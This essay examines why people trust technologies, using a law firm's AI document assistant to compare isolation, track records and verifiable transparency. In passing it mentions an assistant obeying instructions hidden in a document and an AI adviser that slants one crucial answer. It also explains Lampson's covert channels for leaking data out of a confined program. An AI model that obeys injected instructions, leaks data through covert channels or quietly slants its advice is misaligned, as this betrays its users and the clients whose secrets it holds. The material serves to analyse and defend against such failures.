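# Three bases for trusting a technology: institutional design, track record and verifiable transparency

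## What trust in a technology is, and three reasons for it

Trust in a technology is a person's readiness to depend on a device, program or service without checking or controlling everything it does. People have little choice but to depend in this way on lifts, medicines and bank software. Philip Nickel (2011) points out in *Trust in Technological Systems* that even a trained engineer doesn't know enough about all the machines in an ordinary life to make a calculated choice about each. People rely on rougher reasons instead, which philosophers, sociologists, reliability engineers and computer-security researchers have studied.

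A law firm uses an AI assistant to read confidential documents, such as draft contracts, medical reports and the papers of an unannounced merger. The vendor claims that the assistant never leaks them. But the assistant might repeat a clause from one client's file in an answer to another client, or follow an outsider's instruction, hidden in a document, to send the text elsewhere. An employee of the vendor might also open the stored files. Why should the firm believe the vendor's claim?

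One answer is that the documents cannot get out, because the assistant runs on a machine with no outgoing connection and the vendor's staff have no key to the storage. This is structural isolation, an arrangement that denies a system or its operators the means or the motive to do harm. In an organisation, it takes the form of institutional design, meaning separated powers, independent overseers and rules that bind the operator. For example, a vendor's engineers might need an outside trustee's consent to open a client's file. A vendor might also owe a ruinous penalty for any leak, although the penalty affects only the motive.

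The firm might hear instead that the assistant has handled two million documents over three years without a known leak. That is a track record, the observed history of a system's successes and failures in stated conditions. Nickel quotes a textbook definition of reliability in engineering as the probability that an item will do its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If the assistant has handled only short English contracts, its record is evidence about that kind of document, and not necessarily about longer contracts or other languages. Some leaks may also have gone unnoticed, because copying a document doesn't visibly change it.

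Or the vendor may let the firm check for itself. The vendor publishes the program, and the hardware issues a signed statement of which program it is running, so that the firm, a competitor, or a journalist with the right skills can compare the two. Public verifiability, also called verifiable transparency, means that outsiders can check a claim without taking the claimant's word for it. Here, the comparison lets them check which program is running, but not whether that program leaks data.

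Each of these answers gives the firm a basis of trust, meaning a kind of reason for relying on something. Structural isolation concerns what the assistant and its operator are able to do, the track record what the assistant has done, and public verifiability, in this example, what the assistant is. The three are not quite the same kind of basis, because public verifiability is a way of finding things out, and an outsider may want to use it to check whether the isolation exists.

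### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do what you need. The philosopher Richard Holton described reliance in nearly these words in 1994, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that a person can therefore rely on a thing while doubting that it will do what they need. The partner who uploads the merger papers relies on the assistant even if she feels uneasy about it.

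Trusting something means relying on it when you do not or cannot check or compel the outcome, which leaves you exposed to failure. The exposure comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some point, the more you monitor and constrain someone, the less you trust them. A partner who reads every outgoing message relies on the assistant for its summaries but hardly trusts it to keep secrets. Trust also has a scope. The political theorist Russell Hardin described it as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. A firm may trust the assistant to keep a contract secret but not to interpret one.

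Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. It belongs to the technology, while trust belongs to the person, so people can trust a technology more or less than it deserves. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when its automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

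Philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that is in fact trustworthy. If a law firm trusts a system because it has run for three years without a fault, and the system loses a client's papers in the fourth, the firm's trust was justified but not well-grounded. All three bases can justify trust, but they can't guarantee that it is well-grounded.

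Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance slightly differently, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and people act on the intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but leave it off because switching it on takes longer than the manoeuvre. The definition of trust as exposed reliance loses some of this detail, but it rightly comes with a warning that counting how often people use a system measures reliance, which workload or the lack of an alternative may explain as well as trust does.

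### The dispute over trusting machines

Many philosophers of trust would say that exposed reliance is not enough for trust. Annette Baier, who set the terms of the discussion in 1986, distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react to failure. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by C. Thi Nguyen, illustrates the test with a colleague who passes your door at five to noon every day, so you treat her steps as the signal to go and teach. If she stays at home one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint against her. If she had promised to knock, you would feel betrayed. A broken alarm clock may likewise disappoint you, but you would not feel betrayed by it. Baier's explanation was that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards you, not on their habits or fear. Karen Jones applied the point to machinery in 1996, in a line that Nickel quotes: "One can only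 trust things that have wills."

The case against trust in AI has been developed most fully for medicine. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares a burglar with a patient. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. The patient has a chronic illness and goes to the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only the patient's reliance is trust. Hatherley argues that the patient's relationship with his doctor has two features that it could not have with a diagnostic program. First, the doctor has a motive to act in his interest, whereas the program has no motives. Second, the doctor takes on an obligation, so the patient can blame her if she fails him. When a program misses a fatal illness, people instead look to blame the designer, the supervising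 clinician or the hospital. On this view, saying that one trusts an AI system is like saying that one trusts the sun to rise. Hatherley thinks the European Union's experts should use the term "reliable AI" and reserve the word "trust" for beings with agency.

Joanna Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, makes a conceptual claim and a practical one. The conceptual claim is that trust holds between peers, and that people and software are not peers. Few of the other writers share this definition, since a child can trust a parent and a patient can trust a surgeon. The practical claim is that no one should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it for accountability. Developers keep logs of who wrote which code and why, document their tests, and are liable for damage unless they can prove due diligence. Bryson fears that an AI system with legal personality would be "the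 ultimate shell company", which its owners could hide behind. One can accept the practical claim and still think people trust machines. But it is weaker for systems with many uses. Bryson says we can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task, and only that task, which suits a system with one job. People use large language models, the kind of program behind a document assistant, for far more than their makers trained them for. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual notion of reliability breaks down in such cases.

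Nickel argues the other side from the anger people feel at a car that will not start, or at a computer that will not print the last chapter of a dissertation. If they had only predicted that the machine would work, anger would make no sense, because a likely event can fail to happen even when the odds were judged correctly. The fitting response to a failed prediction is puzzlement. Nobody is entitled to be angry at a coin that lands tails after a bet on heads, but a person may well be angry at a coin that a vending machine refuses, because coins are supposed to work as money and are not supposed to land heads. On this entitlement account, to trust a thing is to be willing to rely on its performance for something you value, while holding that the performance is worth relying on and that you are entitled to rely on it. The entitlement comes primarily from the thing's function. For example,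 a writer who saves a document in the evening takes herself to be entitled to find it there in the morning. This entitlement is not a legal claim, but it is more than permission to hold a belief.

Nickel argues that trust in a car is trust in the car itself, despite the obvious objection that it is really trust in the company that made it. The argument uses the principle that I can trust something to perform in a certain way only if there is a real possibility that I, or someone I care about, will rely on that very thing to perform that way. When I turn the key, I rely on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees built the ignition, but they do not fire it, so I neither rely on them nor trust them to fire it.

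The argument works well for a car in a driveway but less well for the document assistant, because the vendor's staff still run the servers every day, may replace the model overnight, and perhaps can read the logs. By Nickel's own principle, the law firm then trusts two parties for two performances. It trusts the assistant not to paste one client's clause into another client's draft, and it trusts the vendor's staff not to open the files. Evidence about one performance is not by itself evidence about the other, and a claim that "the system never leaks" does not distinguish between them.

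The argument from anger also has a gap, which Nickel concedes. He sets out to show that people have this attitude towards machines, not that it is legitimate in the deepest sense. Someone who agrees with Hatherley could accept that people feel anger in every case and still call it a mistake.

Nguyen distinguishes trust from reliance differently. In his sense, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope thinks about the rock. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but he tests each step and so does not trust it. Nguyen describes trust as a lasting disposition that a moment of doubt does not end, and he thinks limited creatures need it because they cannot question everything at once. He also takes Baier's test seriously. People who have lived through earthquakes speak of no longer trusting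 the ground, and others say that their shaking hands or failing memory betrayed them. He explains this by saying that we take such things into our own agency, so when they fail, something we had treated as part of ourselves has failed.

Like Nickel, Nguyen denies that trust in a technology is always really trust in its manufacturer. A climber holding an old rope asks what has happened to it since it was made, not whether its manufacturer meant well. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work internally, so trust in the makers cannot fully account for trust in the systems.

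Jonathan Tallant (2019) makes the same point about ladders in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*. He argues that people really do trust ladders to hold their weight, and that anyone who thinks only persons can be trusted has to explain this away. As his title suggests, whether people can trust a thing is a separate question from whether they should.

Nguyen presents his account as describing one form of trust alongside the kind directed at agents, but in some cases what counts as trust in one sense does not in the other. The people of Königsberg are said to have timed their day by Immanuel Kant's afternoon walk. Once they had stopped thinking about it, they trusted him in Nguyen's sense but merely relied on him in Baier's.

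There is a practical reason to use the word "trust" for machines as well as people. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one, and a person with doubts about an assistant can only decline to use it. Many people do not have that choice. A junior lawyer whose firm has adopted the assistant will rely on it whatever she thinks of it. "Distrust" describes her position, because she relies on the assistant but keeps checking its work, or worries when she cannot check. The word also implies reproach, which people may want to express when a large company runs the technology for its own purposes.

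The opposite worry is that people will carry the warm associations of "trust" over to technology. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, predicts that people will mistake conversational AI for a friend when it is a service, and that the companies behind it will exploit the error. He thinks people already make the same error with corporations. Whether the wider use of "trust" helps wary users more than it makes others complacent depends on how people talk and react, so conceptual argument will not settle it.

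Isolation, a good record and open inspection are reasons to rely on the assistant whichever account of trust is right. If Hatherley is right, the firm should call the assistant reliable and claim nothing more. If Nickel is right, the same facts help to show that its performance is worth relying on, which is half of what trust requires on his account. If Nguyen is right, they are reasons to stop thinking about leaks for a while. The dispute does matter after a failure, because a firm that speaks of a "betrayal" by its assistant may forget to ask what the vendor owes it.

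### Older lists of reasons

The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied the institutional sources of economic structure between 1840 and 1920 in *Production of Trust* (1985). Three forms of trust production that go back to her work are described in a later paper she co-wrote, *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017). Process-based trust grows out of past exchange with the same partner or from the partner's reputation. Characteristics-based trust rests on who the partner is, such as a shared family or ethnic background. Institution-based trust rests on formal structures such as professional licences. Schilke and colleagues propose that different degrees of uncertainty call for different bases, so no one form is best for every deal.

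Lee and See divide what people know about an automatic system into performance (what it does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They use "process" differently from Zucker's tradition, where it means a history of dealings.

Schneier lists four things that lead people to behave in a trustworthy way: morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technologies. He first published the list in 2012, and in 2025 he divided it into two groups. Morals and reputation support trust between people who know each other, while laws and technologies compel good conduct and so allow trust among strangers. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town, but a global delivery service needs the kind of trust that laws and technologies support. His example of an Uber ride blurs the division a little. Passenger and driver are safe from each other partly because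 the company watches both, and partly because both want good star ratings, which are a form of reputation managed by software.

The last list comes from computer security. *Three approaches to computer security* (2008), a blog post by the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska on The Invisible Things, describes correctness, isolation and obscurity. Correctness means software without bugs or malicious code. Isolation means splitting a system into pieces so that a compromised piece cannot affect the others. Obscurity means accepting that bugs exist and making them hard to exploit, for example by randomizing a program's location in memory.

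| List | Nearest to institutional design or isolation | Nearest to track record | Nearest to public verifiability | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zucker | institution-based | process-based | none | characteristics-based |
| Lee and See | none | performance | process | purpose |
| Schneier | laws, security technologies | reputation | none | morals |
| The Invisible Things | isolation | none | correctness, in part | obscurity |

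The matches are rough, and public verifiability has the weakest. Lee and See's "process" comes near it, but concerns an operator's understanding of the machine in front of him, whereas public verifiability lets a stranger check a vendor's claim from outside. Correctness also falls short, because a company can establish it in private. The security list includes nothing like a track record, and Rutkowska's replies to her readers explain why. She counted something as a security mechanism only if it stopped an attack before its first step, and she regarded the detection of attacks as a last line of defence that verifies that the other mechanisms work.

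Obscurity is not one of the three bases because a defence that depends on hiding the design may protect the documents but gives an outsider no grounds for trusting it.

Shared characteristics, the designers' purpose and a person's morals all bear on what the trusted party wants, which none of the three bases addresses directly. Rutkowska saw the same limit in technical tools. She expected safe programming languages and code verifiers to remove implementation bugs some day, perhaps in fifty years, but she did not believe they could decide whether a piece of code behaves maliciously. She thought that was in many cases an ethical problem and no longer one for computer science.

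Paaßen and colleagues show how much the omission can matter. They imagine a system that scores people's risk of future illness and that independent agencies have certified as meeting every requirement on the list. A health insurer then uses it to set premiums. They argue that a customer may still distrust the system for any of three reasons: the insurer would earn more from high scores, even if the scores are not in fact high; she cannot see how the scoring works; or a machine should not make such a decision at all. The three bases can address the first two. A rule against profiting from high scores, which is a form of institutional design, would remove the insurer's motive, and open inspection would let the customer, or someone acting for her, see how the scoring works. No evidence about the system can answer the third objection, that a machine should not make the decision.

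The law firm faces a similar gap if it wants more than secrecy. An assistant that never leaks a page could still recommend a litigation service because the service pays the assistant's vendor a commission, much as Schneier imagines a chatbot recommending a hotel because of a kickback. *The Levels of Trust*, Goldhaber's newsletter post about AI advisers, describes an adviser that tells the truth 99 per cent of the time and slants its answer in the one case that matters. That adviser would still have an excellent record if someone counted its right answers.

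Omitting motives can be defended, because nobody observes a motive directly. The firm infers its vendor's motives from the vendor's sources of income and the rules that bind it, from its past conduct, and from whatever it has opened to inspection. These are the same three kinds of evidence, used here to judge motives. The defence is largely convincing for companies, but less so for the model itself, if one thinks that a model has anything like values, because a model has no salary or ownership structure from which to infer them.

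A track record also has a limit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an employer who treats the women on his staff well for years because he wants to keep them near him for his daydreams. His conduct is good and predictable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. They would object partly on moral grounds and partly because he may stop treating them well if the daydreams end. Similarly, a vendor that keeps its clients' files sealed only because nobody has offered enough money for them has the same record as an honest vendor until someone does.

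## When trust is needed at all

A guarantee seems to make trust unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if something guaranteed that other people would come through for us, we would not need to trust them. A guarantee against leaks would end the law firm's exposure to them, so the firm would still rely on the assistant but would no longer have to trust it.

A guarantee removes the need for trust only if it means certainty. The guarantee that comes with a kettle is only a promise to pay if the kettle breaks. A vendor can likewise promise to compensate the firm if news of the merger leaks, but the money wouldn't make the merger secret again. Certainty is rare outside mathematics, so people decide how much to check, how much to compel, and how much to leave to trust.

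### Trust before monitoring

Social scientists often define trust by reference to monitoring. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote in 1988 that trust matters "before one can monitor the actions of … others". The sociologist Diego Gambetta, in a definition that *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes, called trust the level of subjective probability that one agent assigns to another performing a particular action, before he can monitor the action and whether or not he ever could. The management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party.

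These definitions differ on whether a guarantee leaves room for trust. Suppose the firm became certain that the assistant would not leak. If trust is a probability, the firm now trusts the assistant as much as possible, because certainty is a probability of one. But if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, no trust is involved, because the firm has nothing left to be vulnerable to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Gambetta in connection with "risk-assessment" views, on which we trust people whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low. Critics object that these views don't distinguish trust from mere reliance.

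So the argument from guarantees holds only if vulnerability is part of trust. There is a practical reason to accept that it is. A firm that asks how vulnerable it is will also ask what a leak would cost and what a check would save, and it can't answer either question from a probability alone.

### Confidence and assurance

People never think to check most of the things they depend on. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann calls this attitude confidence. People are confident that politicians will try to avoid war and that passing cars will not leave the road and hit them. They go out every morning without a weapon and don't consider taking one.

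Trust, in Luhmann's sense, requires a choice, such as whether to buy a used car or hire a babysitter. This distinguishes it from confidence. When their trust is disappointed, people regret their own decision, whereas they blame something outside themselves when their confidence is. Luhmann adds that the possible damage must be greater than the advantage sought, since otherwise the decision is an ordinary calculation.

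On this account, the difference between confidence and trust doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. The partner who picked the assistant from four competing products trusted it, and may regret the choice. The client who sends the firm a medical report without knowing that software will read it has only confidence. Yet both depend on the report staying secret and neither can check that it does, so both trust in the wider sense of exposed reliance. Confidence can turn into trust once people see a way to avoid the relationship. Luhmann's example is elections, which let voters choose whom to depend on. He thinks their trust turns back into confidence when they come to believe that voting makes no difference. A law firm would turn its clients' confidence into trust if it began asking them whether software may read their files.

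An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) connects confidence with the power to punish. A woman who calls in a plumber can deal with him in confidence because they both know she can impose formal and informal sanctions on him. If she left her baby with him until her husband came home, she would be trusting him, presumably because no sanction could make up for harm to the baby.

*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), by Toshio and Midori Yamagishi, distinguishes assurance from trust. It defines assurance as the perception that a partner's incentives will lead him to cooperate, and trust as a bias in how someone evaluates incomplete information about a partner. A penalty clause gives the law firm assurance about its vendor. If the firm has no such clause but thinks well of the vendor's staff, it has trust.

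Relying on assurance can mean missing better opportunities. The Yamagishis argue that people commonly deal with uncertainty by staying with partners whose cooperation the relationship itself secures, and that they lose more by staying as better opportunities appear elsewhere. Trust helps them to leave. The Yamagishis assumed that such committed relations play a larger part in Japan than in the United States, and predicted that Americans would be more trusting. In their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, most of their predictions held. Americans expressed more trust in people in general and cared more about reputation, while Japanese respondents saw more use in dealing through personal relations. A questionnaire in two countries cannot show that committed relations caused the difference. The firm could still miss opportunities in this way, because a ten-year contract that binds the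 vendor also binds the firm when a better assistant comes along.

One advantage of assurance is that people can recognise it without statistics. For users who cannot work with probabilities, Nickel recommends evidence that a failure would lead to an effective sanction against the designer, and evidence that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their own reputations on the product. Both kinds of evidence show that somebody has a motive to prevent leaks, but not that they are able to.

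The motive may not last either, because reputation provides assurance only while it is worth more than the secrets. Dasgupta (1988), in *Trust as a Commodity*, treats reputation as a capital asset and observes that both honest and dishonest people invest in it, so both may behave honestly for different reasons.

### Whether checking drives out trust

Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her point with someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the friend's car. By the end of the journey, there seems to be no trust left. A little monitoring doesn't destroy trust, but philosophers have found it hard to specify how much does.

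The philosopher J. Adam Carter distinguishes between limiting the damage if things go wrong and making it less likely that they go wrong. Parents who lend a teenager the car for a summer job can buy extra insurance, which limits the damage, and still trust the teenager. Following the car to prevent trouble seems incompatible with trust. On Carter's distinction, the firm can let the assistant open only one client's file at a time, which limits what a single leak could reveal, and still trust it. Reading every outgoing message would be more like following the car.

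Even heavy monitoring doesn't remove the need for some trust. A law firm partner who reads every outgoing message still trusts the vendor to delete the files when the case ends. In *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025) give the example of legal clients, who rely on the profession's standards and oversight but also trust their particular lawyer to represent their interests. The oversight makes it easier to trust a lawyer they have just met.

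People sometimes decline to monitor a friend out of respect, but this reason does not apply to machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers G. E. M. Anscombe and J. L. Austin thought you could insult someone by refusing to believe what they tell you. Reading a program's logs does not insult the program, though the vendor's engineers may resent an audit. Checking the assistant mostly takes time and money, which the firm can compare with the benefit.

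### What a check is worth

Suppose a check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of failures, and a failure has probability *p* and costs *L*. Without the check, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L*. With it, the firm pays *c* and expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* from the failures the check misses. The check therefore reduces the expected loss from failures by *p* × *d* × *L*, and it is worth its cost when that amount exceeds *c*.

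Suppose a paralegal reads each memo that the assistant has drafted for someone outside the firm. In this invented example, her time costs $30 a memo, she catches nine leaks in ten, and a leak costs the firm $5,000. If 2 per cent of memos contain a leak, checking a memo saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $90, so the firm should check them. If only 0.2 per cent do, it saves $9, and the firm should send the memos unread. The check breaks even at a leak rate of $30 ÷ (0.9 × $5,000), or one memo in 150.

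The check reduces the firm's exposure but doesn't remove it. If the assistant's leak rate is 2 per cent and the paralegal misses one leak in ten, the firm still expects to lose $10 a memo, the same as it would with a leak rate of 0.2 per cent and no check. A firm that checks a mediocre assistant is therefore as exposed as one that doesn't check a good assistant, even though the second firm looks much more trusting.

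Each of the three bases changes a different part of the calculation:

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Value of the check | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 0.9 | $5,000 | $30 | $90 | yes |
| A good record lowers the estimate of *p* | 0.2% | 0.9 | $5,000 | $30 | $9 | no |
| Isolation keeps any leak inside the firm, which lowers *L* | 2% | 0.9 | $500 | $30 | $9 | no |
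| Good record, and verifiability lowers *c* | 0.2% | 0.9 | $5,000 | $5 | $9 | yes |

Isolation can also lower *p*, for example by cutting the network connection through which text would escape. A track record changes only the firm's estimate of *p*, not the assistant itself. Isolation and a good record both give the firm less reason to check, while verifiability gives it more, because a cheap check is worth making even when failures are rare. Verifiability can also raise *d*, but that helps little once failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, a perfect check would be worth $10 instead of $9.

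The rule doesn't account for the need to keep the firm's estimate of *p* current. That estimate came from earlier checks, and if a favorable estimate leads the firm to stop checking, it will not notice when a new version of the model starts to leak more. Reading one memo in twenty would keep the estimate current, at an average cost of $1.50 a memo.

The value of *d* is also unreliable when someone is trying to get past the check. A paralegal who catches nine accidental leaks in ten may catch none that an outsider has designed to look like ordinary text. Averages are also a poor guide when the possible loss is very large. If a leaked merger would cost $5 million, the break-even probability falls to about one in 150,000, and few firms could say whether their assistant leaks more or less often than that. A firm that a single leak would bankrupt should not base its decision on the average loss.

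Nickel thinks people are better off when they have sound reasons for their trust, but he accepts that finding those reasons takes time and attention that are sometimes better used elsewhere.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some tasks are hard to do, but checking the result takes very little effort. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, most people would have to try one divisior after another. If someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows whether the answer is right, whether it came from a mathematician, a faulty program or a known liar. In the rule, *c* is close to zero and *d* is close to one, so the check is worth making however reliable the source is, and nobody has to trust it.

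Some of a document assistant's answers are much harder to check than others. If it says that clause 14 on page 212 caps the seller's liability, a lawyer can turn to page 212. If it says that nothing in 4,000 pages caps the seller's liability, she can confirm this only by reading them all or having someone else do it, which is the work she wanted to avoid. One example can establish that something exists, but establishing that it doesn't usually takes an exhaustive search.

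The vendor's claim that the assistant never leaks is difficult to verify. One leaked memo would refute it, but no number of clean memos can prove it, because the claim also covers memos the assistant has not yet written.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A mathematical proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases, and a computer can check the proof. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its software breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

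One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A whole number can be defined as even when it equals some whole number added to itself. If *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, the proof has to produce a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. That number is *r* + *s*, because (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). A language model may have found *r* + *s* by understanding the problem, by copying a textbook or by luck. The kernel checks the equation the same way in each case, and the result covers every pair of even numbers, so the reader need not trust the model.

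She does have to trust the checker, which includes the kernel and the computer that runs it, and someone has to check those as well. She must also confirm that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Suppose the definition of "even" had allowed fractions. Then 7 would count as even, because 3.5 + 3.5 = 7, and so would every other whole number. The kernel would still accept the theorem, and the theorem would be true, but it would not be about even numbers in the ordinary sense. The kernel cannot detect this mistake because it checks the proof only against the statement, not against what the author meant. Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, though in advanced mathematics a short statement may depend on a long chain of definitions.

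Formal proof helps most when a model produces results faster than people can read them. A mathematician can check a result that comes with a Lean proof by running the checker and reading the statement, without knowing anything about the model. Otherwise, she has to follow the argument herself or rely on somebody who has. If a specialist takes a week to referee one paper without a formal proof, a hundred would take about two years.

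The law firm can make only limited use of this method. A proof might show that an ordinary program has no instruction that writes to the network. To prove that an assistant never reveals a secret, somebody would first have to define "reveal" formally, in a way that covers hints and paraphrases as well as copied sentences. If the definition were poor, the assistant could still leak the secret despite the proof.

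### The claim that blockchains are "trustless"

Blockchain advocates have gone furthest in claiming that technology can make trust unnecessary. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no bank or other intermediary in charge. Early advocates called it "trustless". De Filippi and colleagues give three reasons why the label caught on: code replaces the intermediary, machines enforce the rules, and participants can see and validate one another's transactions.

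Several techniques make this possible. Only the holder of a secret key can authorise a payment from the matching account. Mathematical fingerprints link each block of transactions to the one before, so later tampering shows. The computers must agree on each new transaction before it enters the record. They also all run the same code, so no single operator can stop or alter a program.

De Filippi and colleagues reply that no system can be perfectly trustless and that a blockchain is better described as a "confidence machine". It makes people more confident about how the system will behave, but only if they can trust those who run it. The protections fail if participants who control a majority of the network, usually quoted as 51 per cent, collude. Founders, developers, large groups of validators and currency exchanges can also influence what other participants do. The applications that people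 use to reach a blockchain may be faulty or deliberately deceptive.

A lawsuit in England suggests that Bitcoin's owners still need to trust someone when something goes wrong that the code did not provide for. Tulip Trading, a company whose founder Craig Wright claimed to have invented Bitcoin, alleged that someone had stolen crypto-assets worth £3 billion from it. It argued that Bitcoin's core developers had a duty to restore its control by writing a software patch. The High Court held that owners could not realistically be said to entrust their property to a changing and unidentified group of developers. The Court of Appeal thought such a duty was possible, because only the core developers could patch the software. Both courts had to consider whom the owners of bitcoin depend on.

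Users of a blockchain don't have to trust any single named intermediary to keep the record, which matters to people who have good reason to doubt their bank or government. They can check past payments easily and reliably, but they still have to trust that a majority of the participants who maintain the record won't collude in the future. This may or may not be an improvement on trusting one institution.

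De Filippi and colleagues take the term "confidence" from Luhmann but use it slightly differently. They associate it with a feeling of certainty about systems and processes, whereas for Luhmann it depends on not considering an alternative. Someone who deliberately moves her savings from a bank into bitcoin has considered an alternative, so by Luhmann's definition she is trusting, however certain she feels.

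### When people cannot check, or did not choose

The share *d* in the rule should count only the failures that somebody catches while the loss is still avoidable. An audit the next morning might find nine leaks in ten and improve the estimate of *p*, but it would come too late to help the clients whose documents had leaked. Checks also cause delay. If the assistant answers two hundred lawyers within seconds, a ten-minute review of each answer would remove much of the reason for using the assistant.

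People often have to trust one another without full information. Reviews in History's *Why We Need a History of Trust* points out that we don't have time to check the professional competence of everyone our health and lives may depend on. At some point we have to stop gathering information and decide, partly on trust.

Others never get to decide, as in Schneier's example of the local police, whom people have to trust because the town has no other law enforcement. He then corrects himself, saying that people have no choice but to *entrust* themselves to such bodies, and he expects the same with AI. The correction is useful because people can be exposed to a system's failures without being willing to rely on it.

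Nickel shows how easily researchers can miss this. He discusses a 2007 paper on electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates. According to the paper, the rulers' courts appointed an electoral college of several thousand citizens, more than four-fifths of them men. The paper suggested that the clearest sign of voters' trust in the system might be that nobody had asked for a recount and no fraud had been recorded. It did not address what the citizens who were not allowed to vote thought.

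Nickel says that asking whether people trust the system could mean asking whether they put up with it, which they might do grudgingly and while thinking it dangerous. It could also mean asking whether they would choose it if they had a real alternative, and would feel entitled to fair and secure performance from it. He thinks only the second question is really about trust, although he admits that it matters less in practice for people who have no alternative.

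The rule for checking has a similar limitation, because it applies only when whoever pays for the check also bears the loss. The client whose medical report is in the firm's files did not choose the assistant and cannot inspect it, yet she would bear much of the harm from a leak. Suppose a leak costs $5,000 in all, of which the firm bears $1,000. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, the paralegal's $30 check is then worth $18 to the firm, but $90 to the firm and client together. A firm that considers only its own losses will not make the check. If the law made the firm pay the full $5,000, the check would be worth making. Schneier asks for penalties on the companies behind AI systems that are large enough to have this effect.

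## Arguments from structure: isolating the machine and its operators

Harm requires a means and, unless it is an accident, a motive. Arguments from structure rely on arrangements that remove one of these, so that the character of the people involved matters less. For example, a penalty for leaks works only on the vendor's motive, while cutting the assistant's network connection removes only a means of leaking.

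Removing the means to cause harm usually protects better than removing the motive, because accidents happen without a motive. For example, an assistant might paste one client's clause into another client's draft by mistake. A penalty can prevent that only indirectly, by making the vendor's engineers more careful.

The argument depends on a complete list of means or motives. If text can leave the firm by five routes and the engineers have closed four, someone who knows about the fifth can still take everything. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it is hard because it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. They also warn that a mechanism nobody can defeat may create false confidence in the system around it.

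### How a confined program can leak

The law firm's problem is older than modern AI. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants the program to send information to nobody but the customer. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the problem its name. The customer can see a program's wrong answers but generally has no sign that it is leaking data.

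Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can store the data and return it when its owner next runs the program, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also hide information in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy.

Other leaks use parts of the computer that weren't built for communication. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Suppose the confined program has read-only access to a file, and the confined program's owner runs a second program that keeps trying to write to that file. To send a 1, the confined program opens the file, and the second program's attempt fails. To send a 0, it leaves the file closed, and the attempt succeeds. The two programs use two more files to signal when each is ready for the next bit, so the confined program can send a whole message without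 writing anything.

The program can even send a message without using files. It can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes how fast the whole machine runs, and another program can time the difference. The signal is noisy, but Lampson notes that a suitable code will get the message through, slowly, as long as the program has some effect on the machine.

Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were never meant to carry information. His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. He thought this impractical, because even a request to the operating system to open a file can carry a signal. A confined program may therefore call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The customer must also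 control everything the program sends through legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity.

Enforcement can slow a system down. According to slides from a Purdue University course, Steven Lipner found in a 1975 reply that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels seems to slow it unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much information a channel can carry.

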